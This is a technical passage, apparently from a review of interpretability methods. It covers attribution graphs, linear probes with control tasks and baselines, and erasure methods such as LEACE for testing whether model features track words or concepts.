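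The graph can also show where the model combines words. Ameisen and colleagues point out that because a feature's inputs add up before the threshold, a feature that is active on x + y and on z + w must also be active on x + w or z + y. For example, if a feature for sums equal to 5 responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 in a single step, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Likewise, a feature for feeling good that only adds its inputs cannot respond to "very happy" and "not sad" without also responding to "very sad" or "not happy". With fixed attention, it needs an intermediate feature, perhaps one for "not" together with "sad". In arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found such intermediate features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

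### Fixed attention and error terms

With the attention weights held fixed, the graph shows what attention carries from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the first position. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits why the model attended to that token, which is that it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

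This limitation can make a feature look more lexical than it is. If "she" causes a later position to attend to the correct one of two emotion words, the arrow comes from the emotion word, and "she" gets no attribution. Ordinary gradients do include the effect of small changes in attention, but not large ones.

The error terms hide a different part of the computation because they feed into features but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one stops there. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to its source. If the transcoder has no feature for repeatedly checking a lock, the fear feature's main input may be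 an error term at "time". Dictionaries trained for sparsity tend to favour common tokens, so the missing part may well contain more context than the part the graph shows.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. For example, a graph for "There is nothing to fear" does not show why the fear feature is inactive unless the researcher adds that feature by hand. Ameisen and colleagues looked for inactive features that matter by comparing pairs of prompts and studying the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

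The transcoder might also produce the right outputs using a different mechanism from the model's. To check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the real model and found that the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graphs. When they perturbed both the real model and its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

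### Tracing the score of a probe

A graph can end at any direction in the residual stream, not only at a next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced the scores of linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Each probe was a difference of means at the last token of the prompt. The researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the model's next token, then switched off the features that occurred in only one graph.

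For toxicity, switching off the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Switching off the features found only in the other graph changed the token every time but barely changed the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the features found only in the probe's graph changed the token in 25% of cases.

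The researchers also tested how well the transcoder features predicted the probe's score on individual prompts. For each concept and layer, they took 100 prompts, recorded which of 100 features were present in each graph, and fitted a linear model. For toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86. Two features from the first layer accounted for most of the predictive power. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. The training pairs make this result likely, since each sets a toxic sentence beside a detoxified version on the same topic, and the offensive words are the most obvious difference.

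For sentiment, the features explained at most 23% of the variance in the probe's score, and only 8% at layer 21, where the probe works best. The feature with the largest weight was present in 87 of 100 film reviews and was almost equally active on positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues conclude that it marks the style of a film review, not whether the review is favourable. However, they describe this same first-layer feature as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity experiment, so at least one of the two labels must be incomplete.

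Truthfulness fell in between, with a rank correlation of up to 0.66, while the features explained at most 14% of the variance for reasoning. The paper also reports 84%, but that figure is for predicting a probe's accuracy at each layer from the overall shape of the graphs. One feature that appeared in the reasoning graphs but never in those for simple recall responds to phrases such as "formal or casual", so it seems to mark a type of question more than the reasoning needed to answer it.

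Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment in reviews depends on negation, metaphor and sentence structure, which a list of features cannot capture. That may be true, but the test recorded only whether a feature was present. A feature with an activation of 0.1 counted as much as one with an activation of 10, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A purely lexical probe that weighed many words by strength could also have been hard to predict from the presence of features alone, so the low figures do not establish that the sentiment probe is compositional.

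### How faithful the shares are

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits this into two conditions. The shares assigned to tokens must predict the effect of changing the input, and the model must have been trained on such changed inputs. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and methods that remove words fail the second.

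Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They randomly set word embeddings to zero, with probabilities that depended on each word's share of the attribution, and measured how much the prediction changed. An earlier version of this test was seriously flawed because methods with higher average scores kept more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, so random scores ranked higher (0.132 versus 0.089).

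When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words, integrated gradients beat random scores at finding words sufficient for the prediction, by 0.504 to 0.427 in one model and 0.458 to 0.365 in the other. In a second test, which removed the highest-scoring words, integrated gradients beat random scores in one model and tied with them in the other, at 0.499 each. Most methods had an advantage only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the model needs context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

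One of Huang and Chan's examples, a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive", resembles "not happy". Most methods tended to highlight "positive" or isolated words near it, while their proposed method, which combines gradients with attention, highlighted the whole phrase. One example is weak evidence, and even a method that highlights all three words does not measure how they interact.

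Agreement between attribution methods is only weak evidence that their attributions are correct. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) divided a sentiment classifier's score among SAE features in GPT-2 small, not among words. For a small neural network trained on those features, integrated gradients, gradient times input and an approximation of Shapley values had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the size of the effect of changing a feature were only 0.20 to 0.28, and they had no significant correlation with its direction.

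The design may explain part of this gap. The shares explained the classifier's score, but the researchers measured effects on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Palit and colleagues found that largely separate features drive a probe and the next token, so the two rankings might differ even if the attributions were perfect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely better than chance. A feature that is no longer active after the deletion contributes little to the score, so its attribution is small however much its activation has changed.

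When a model writes out its reasoning, a word in the question may influence a feature mainly through sentences the model has written since. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the term "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph, which follows influence through the generated tokens. On two question-answering datasets, this method improved faithfulness over attributing each generated token on its own in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%. A researcher studying the fear feature in the middle of a long answer would similarly have to trace the shares of the generated words back to the question.

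## Probing classifiers layer by layer

Probing classifiers, or probes, can examine a whole layer, whereas attribution starts from one feature and looks for the words that activated it. A token-identity probe predicts which token is at a given position, so its accuracy shows how easily the token can still be read from the layer. A concept probe predicts whether, for example, someone in the text is afraid. If it succeeds where the words alone would mislead, the layer represents some meaning beyond the words.

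### Training and testing a probe

To train either probe, a researcher

1. collects texts and labels them (for a token-identity probe, the tokens are the labels);
2. runs the model and stores the vector at a chosen position in every layer;
3. divides the texts into training, validation and test sets;
4. trains a separate probe for each layer without changing the language model, and uses the validation set to choose the probe's settings;
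5. compares the accuracy on the test set across layers and with several baselines.

For a concept probe, the third step matters most. If "afraid" occurs in both the training and the test texts, the probe can learn to associate "afraid" with fear and score well even if nothing in the layer represents a frightened person. The researcher should put each concept word, with all its forms, in only one of the sets. A probe trained on "afraid" and "scared" then has to recognise fear in sentences with "terrified" or "dread".

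Even this split doesn't rule out a lexical explanation. "Terrified" and "scared" have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on one can classify the other from the embeddings alone.

A token-identity probe with a separate output for each token cannot predict tokens absent from training, so it can only be tested on new sentences made up of tokens it has already seen. A probe that compares its output with the embedding matrix can predict new tokens, because the matrix already has a vector for every token.

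### Baselines that see only the words

The most useful baseline is the same probe trained on raw token embeddings, averaged over all the tokens in the sentence, even when the concept probe reads only the vector at the last token. The last token is often a full stop, whose embedding is the same in every sentence, so a baseline that used it alone would score at chance and every layer would look impressive by comparison.

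A second baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. It can learn an exact weight for every word in the training set but has no information about words outside it. Either baseline can be stronger, so the concept probe should have to beat both.

Suppose a concept probe at layer 15 is 92% accurate on 1,000 sentences, half of which describe someone who is afraid. All the accuracies in the table are invented.

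| Test sentences | Bag of words | Average embedding | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| same fear words as in training | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| fear words absent from training | 61% | 79% | 82% |
| same words, different meaning | 50% | 50% | 54% |

The layer-15 probe's 92% accuracy means little, because a probe on the average embedding already reaches 90%, and the layer-15 probe classifies only 20 more sentences correctly. If it corrects 50 of the baseline's errors and makes 30 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about √80, or 9 sentences, so the improvement is probably real but small.

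The last row uses pairs such as "She was afraid, not angry" and "She was angry, not afraid". A classifier that ignores word order gives both sentences the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores 50%. The layer-15 probe scores 54%, which is hardly better. If it had scored 85% on these pairs, the layer would clearly have contained more than a list of words, and comparing 92% with 90% would not have revealed this.

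### Emotion vectors and the words in the stories

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) computed an embedding baseline for emotion vectors like those from the Claude study. Hollowell used six Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. Each emotion vector came from 1,200 stories. Hollowell built one set of vectors from the residual stream two thirds of the way through each model and another from the stories' token embeddings, without running the model.

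In each set, Hollowell found the axis along which the emotions differ most and compared their positions on it with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The correlation was 0.48 to 0.51 for the embeddings and 0.71 to 0.78 for the later layer. Hollowell also compared positions on the second axis with ratings of arousal, or how agitated an emotion is. That correlation was 0.36 to 0.67 for the later layer but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the embeddings, which is not significantly different from zero. The words in the stories could therefore account for a good part of the valence result, but much less of the arousal result.

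The baseline needs the same preparation as the vectors it is compared with. Hollowell prepared both sets by removing directions that vary a good deal in neutral text. Without this step, the embeddings' correlation with valence was below 0.08 in the 2B and 9B models, and the layers would have seemed to create almost all of the valence axis.

Hollowell fitted linear maps between models and found that they could predict the vectors of emotions left out of the fitting. But when the two sets of vectors came from stories on different topics, a bag-of-words baseline with no map matched about 88% of the emotions correctly, as well as the models' vectors did. Hollowell concludes that lexical information alone is enough to do well on this task.

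Gemma 2 ties its input and output embeddings, so Hollowell's check of which output tokens each vector promotes also compares the vectors with token embeddings. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical emotion's own word ranked among the top few thousand of 256,000 tokens from the first layer on. In the 27B models, it started near chance and did not enter the top 10,000 until layer 23 of 46. The same emotions and stories could therefore give a null result in the first half of the largest model and a match in the smaller ones. Hollowell did not test whether the valence axis in the later layers is a direction carried forward from the embeddings or a new one.

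In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that valence can also appear at very different depths in two open models. They had each model write nine stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, then computed emotion vectors at almost every layer. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, the correlation between the vectors' main axis and valence was near zero for the first half of the model and above 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the correlation peaked by layer 16, at 0.79 or 0.83 depending on which stories were used. It dropped to near zero by layer 18 on the stories written by Apertus.

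Gemma probably keeps the information despite this drop. The pattern of similarities among the emotions changed only gradually across its layers, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that valence is still there. It may no longer be the main axis, in which case a probe trained on valence would still find it. The valence direction also shifted from layer to layer, with cosines between neighbouring layers of at most about 0.55, so a direction from one layer is a poor test of the next. Some of this instability may be noise, because nine stories per emotion is a small sample.

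### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it does this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and every occurrence of the word kept that tag. These labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity:

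selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe would have learned meaningless labels nearly as well. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

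Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Control accuracy roughly measures this, since the probe has to identify a word to predict its random tag.

Control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If all the test words are new, control accuracy is at chance, and selectivity provides no information beyond ordinary accuracy. Control tasks are therefore most useful when the researcher cannot keep test words out of the training data.

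Other researchers have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the task trivial and unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy, and the paper reports that it needs less tuning of the probe.

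Selectivity also doesn't distinguish a lexical representation of fear from a compositional one. Fear words have similar vectors, so a probe can learn to label them all "fear" more easily than it can learn random labels for them. The probe would then be highly selective even if the layer represented only individual words.

A better control for this purpose shuffles the real labels among occurrences of the same word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels among vectors at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because a probe might succeed just by detecting a vector's position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how common each label is at each position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by a mean AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the fear example, the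 control probe would learn what fraction of the occurrences of "afraid" come from texts where someone is afraid. A real probe that beats it must distinguish some occurrences of "afraid" from others.

It might do so by memorising short phrases such as "not afraid". A control for this would assign random labels to pairs of words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used such a control for probes that predict the statistics of token pairs.

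### How readable the word remains

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). In English, the linear probes' accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers and declined with depth, with the smallest decline in the large models that generate text. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, stayed at about 0.9 or above in English.

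Selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero, which Li and Subramani attribute to surface correlations. But the control task is almost the same as the real one, because both attach a fixed label to each word form. A layer that encodes words perfectly would also produce low selectivity, so this result is not evidence against lexical encoding. Li and Subramani also caution that predicting lexemes is harder because there are far more of them than grammatical categories, which may explain part of the decline.

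The probe that comes closest to the embedding correlation test is the one that Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained at each layer. It applies a learned map to the internal vector h and compares the result with every token embedding vₜ:

z = Wh + b

score of token t = cos(z, vₜ)

The embeddings stay fixed during training. W starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so the initial score is the raw cosine between the internal vector and each embedding. A weak penalty limits how far W moves from the identity. The improvement during training shows what the raw cosine does not capture.

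W can reverse a rotation that leaves the raw cosine at zero, as can the maps that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. The constant b can cancel a direction that all the vectors share. The probe has limited capacity to memorise because it uses the same map for every token. For Llama 3.2 3B, with 3,072 dimensions and 128,256 tokens, W has about 9.4 million entries, while learning a separate vector for each token would require 394 million.

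Rizwan and colleagues trained the probes on up to 3,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. They used Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, with and without instruction tuning, and two models built to embed whole texts. Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle layers. It became somewhat easier to read in later layers, then harder again near the output.

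They also tested whether the layers reflect meaning or shared words. Each test consists of an anchor, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that shares many of its words:

- anchor: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Random vectors would pass a third of the time, since each of the three pairs is equally likely to be the closest. A pass rate well below a third would mean shared words are making a wrong pair the closest.

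The models made errors of this kind at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction-tuned models did no better than the others until about the middle layers, then improved faster. The two embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

The layers where the word is hardest to read had the highest error rates on these semantic tests, and performance on several other semantic tasks also dipped there. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses the surface form before it has organised the meaning. The probe's strict scoring may also contribute. It counts "scared" for "afraid" as an error, although a layer where the probe confuses the two may still group sentences by the kinds of words they contain.

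The results agree only loosely with Liu and Deng's comparison of feature weights. Word identity is clearest in early layers with both methods, but they cover different models, and the feature comparison examines individual features while the probe uses the whole vector. The late rises in Gemma 2's feature matches and in the probe's accuracy may have different causes, because features near the output match tokens they predict, whereas the probe was trained to identify the current token. In GPT-2 small, the current token remained easy to identify in the middle layers, so the drop at mid-depth may not occur in every model. A researcher would have to run both methods on the same model to find out how many null results come from lost word identity and how many from rewritten embeddings.

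### Predicting the vector from the words

Accuracies for different properties are hard to compare, because some properties are easier to predict than others. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, avoid this problem by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that reconstructs the model's internal vectors from several sets of properties at once. They measure the unexplained variance, which is the squared error divided by the total variation in the vectors. They then refit the regression without one set of properties. The increase in unexplained variance is what that set contributes beyond the others.

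They applied this to BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, and to speech models. The lexical properties were fixed word vectors from another system, fastText. The syntactic properties included part of speech, grammatical relation and position in the sentence. Leaving out either set increased the unexplained variance, but leaving out the lexical properties increased it more. An ordinary probe for parts of speech could have succeeded by recognising words that nearly always have the same part of speech. The encoding probe suggests that BERT's vectors also contain syntactic information that the words do not explain.

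That conclusion depends on how well the fastText vectors stand in for word identity. A linear regression on them may miss some of what distinguishes one word from another, and part of speech could then supply some of the missing information. Shen and colleagues also advise caution in ranking the sets, because a set's contribution depends on how many dimensions it has and how rich it is.

A probe can detect a feature in a layer's activations even when that feature explains very little of them. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds. But an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a set of features, did almost as well when speech sounds were left out of that set.

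The same method works for a single feature if the regression predicts its activation instead of the whole vector. Suppose word identity alone leaves 30% of the fear feature's variance unexplained, a label for whether someone is afraid leaves 55%, and both together leave 28%. Adding the label to word identity then explains only 2 more percentage points of the variance, while adding word identity to the label explains 27 more. The feature would mostly track words, even though its activation correlates with fear.

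### From a layer to a feature

A probe can read a concept from a layer even if the model doesn't use it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues measured how strongly a model's prediction error responds to small changes along a concept's directions, relative to random directions and to a control task. They tracked this measure, called Concept Energy, during the training of two Pythia models. For several concepts, it peaked and then declined while the probe's performance rose to a plateau, so these concepts remained easy to read after the model's predictions had become less sensitive to them.

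A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the vectors preserve all the information in the text, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task. For example, the vector at the full stop in "She was not afraid" might contain "not" and "afraid" separately, and a probe with a hidden layer could combine them even if the model never does. A linear probe cannot combine separate pieces this way, but it can still add up positive and negative weights for words.

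Even if a probe identifies every token correctly from a layer's activations, this does not show that a particular SAE feature in that layer depends on word identity. A feature's activation depends only on the part of the vector along its encoder vector, and the information about the word may lie entirely in other directions. Some features in the layer could still be compositional.

A failed probe is more informative. If a feature activates on "table" and nowhere else, it is a linear detector for "table" with a threshold. So if a well-trained linear probe cannot detect "table" at that layer, no SAE feature there can detect it reliably. Failing to detect a single word doesn't rule out a feature that detects a group of words, since a probe may be unable to distinguish "afraid" from "scared" and still separate both from "table". For the fear feature, the probe should therefore be trained to detect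 whether the current token is any of the fear words.

### Removing the word and testing again

A researcher can test whether a feature depends on the word by removing information about the word from the internal vectors and measuring the feature again. This adapts amnesic probing, a method from 2021 that normally measures changes in the model's predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes the method's controls. The researcher checks that a probe can read the information before the removal but not afterwards, and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Adding the correct labels back should restore most of the lost performance.

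They compared three ways of removing information from BERT:

- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this many times.
- Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class.
- LEACE removes everything that a linear probe could read about the property, with as little change to the vectors as possible.

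The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after information about 45 fine-grained parts of speech was removed. With nothing removed, BERT was right 94.1% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

INLP used 765 projections on vectors of only 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions did even more damage, so the drop to 14.6% cannot show that BERT uses part-of-speech information. The other two methods pass this control.

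Token identity is harder to remove because Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 times as many tokens as dimensions. The differences between the tokens' average vectors probably span the whole space, so removing all of them would leave nothing. The researcher can instead limit the removal to a short list of fear words and their controls.

Another option is to subtract each token's average vector μₜ and add back the overall average μ:

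h′ = h − μₜ + μ

All tokens then have the same average, so a linear probe can no longer identify the token. But if the researcher does this at the feature's own layer, the feature's value before σ changes from e · h to e · h − e · μₜ + e · μ. This only subtracts the feature's average value for the token, which the researcher can do with the table of average activations described earlier, without any intervention. Removing the word at an earlier layer and letting the model continue is more informative, because the later layers then have to compute the feature without it.

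Removing the average vector for "afraid" can also remove some of the concept of fear, because the word mostly occurs where someone is afraid. If the fear feature then weakens, the cause may be the loss of the concept rather than the word. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) raises a similar concern about LEACE. Erasing the language of court summaries from their embeddings made it easier to find matching summaries, but it might also have erased information that other tasks need. A comparison with random directions can't separate the effects of losing the word and losing the concept, because random directions carry little of either. It would help somewhat to compute the averages from texts in which only half the uses of "afraid" describe someone who is afraid.

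Removal can also leave information behind. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a nonlinear probe can readily recover a property after linear erasure, and the model's own MLP layers are also nonlinear. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) therefore describes the effect of LEACE and INLP as reduced linear accessibility, not as the absence of the information. The paper also tests a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. Newly trained probes had an average accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering, because they could compensate with larger weights. Researchers therefore need to train new probes after removal, including a nonlinear one, because the old probe's failure doesn't show that the information is gone.

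As with attention knockout, the removal must either start before later positions can copy the word or also cover the copies. If the fear feature then stays active, it does not depend on the identity of the fear word. If it becomes inactive, the researcher still has to check whether the removal deleted part of the concept along with the word.
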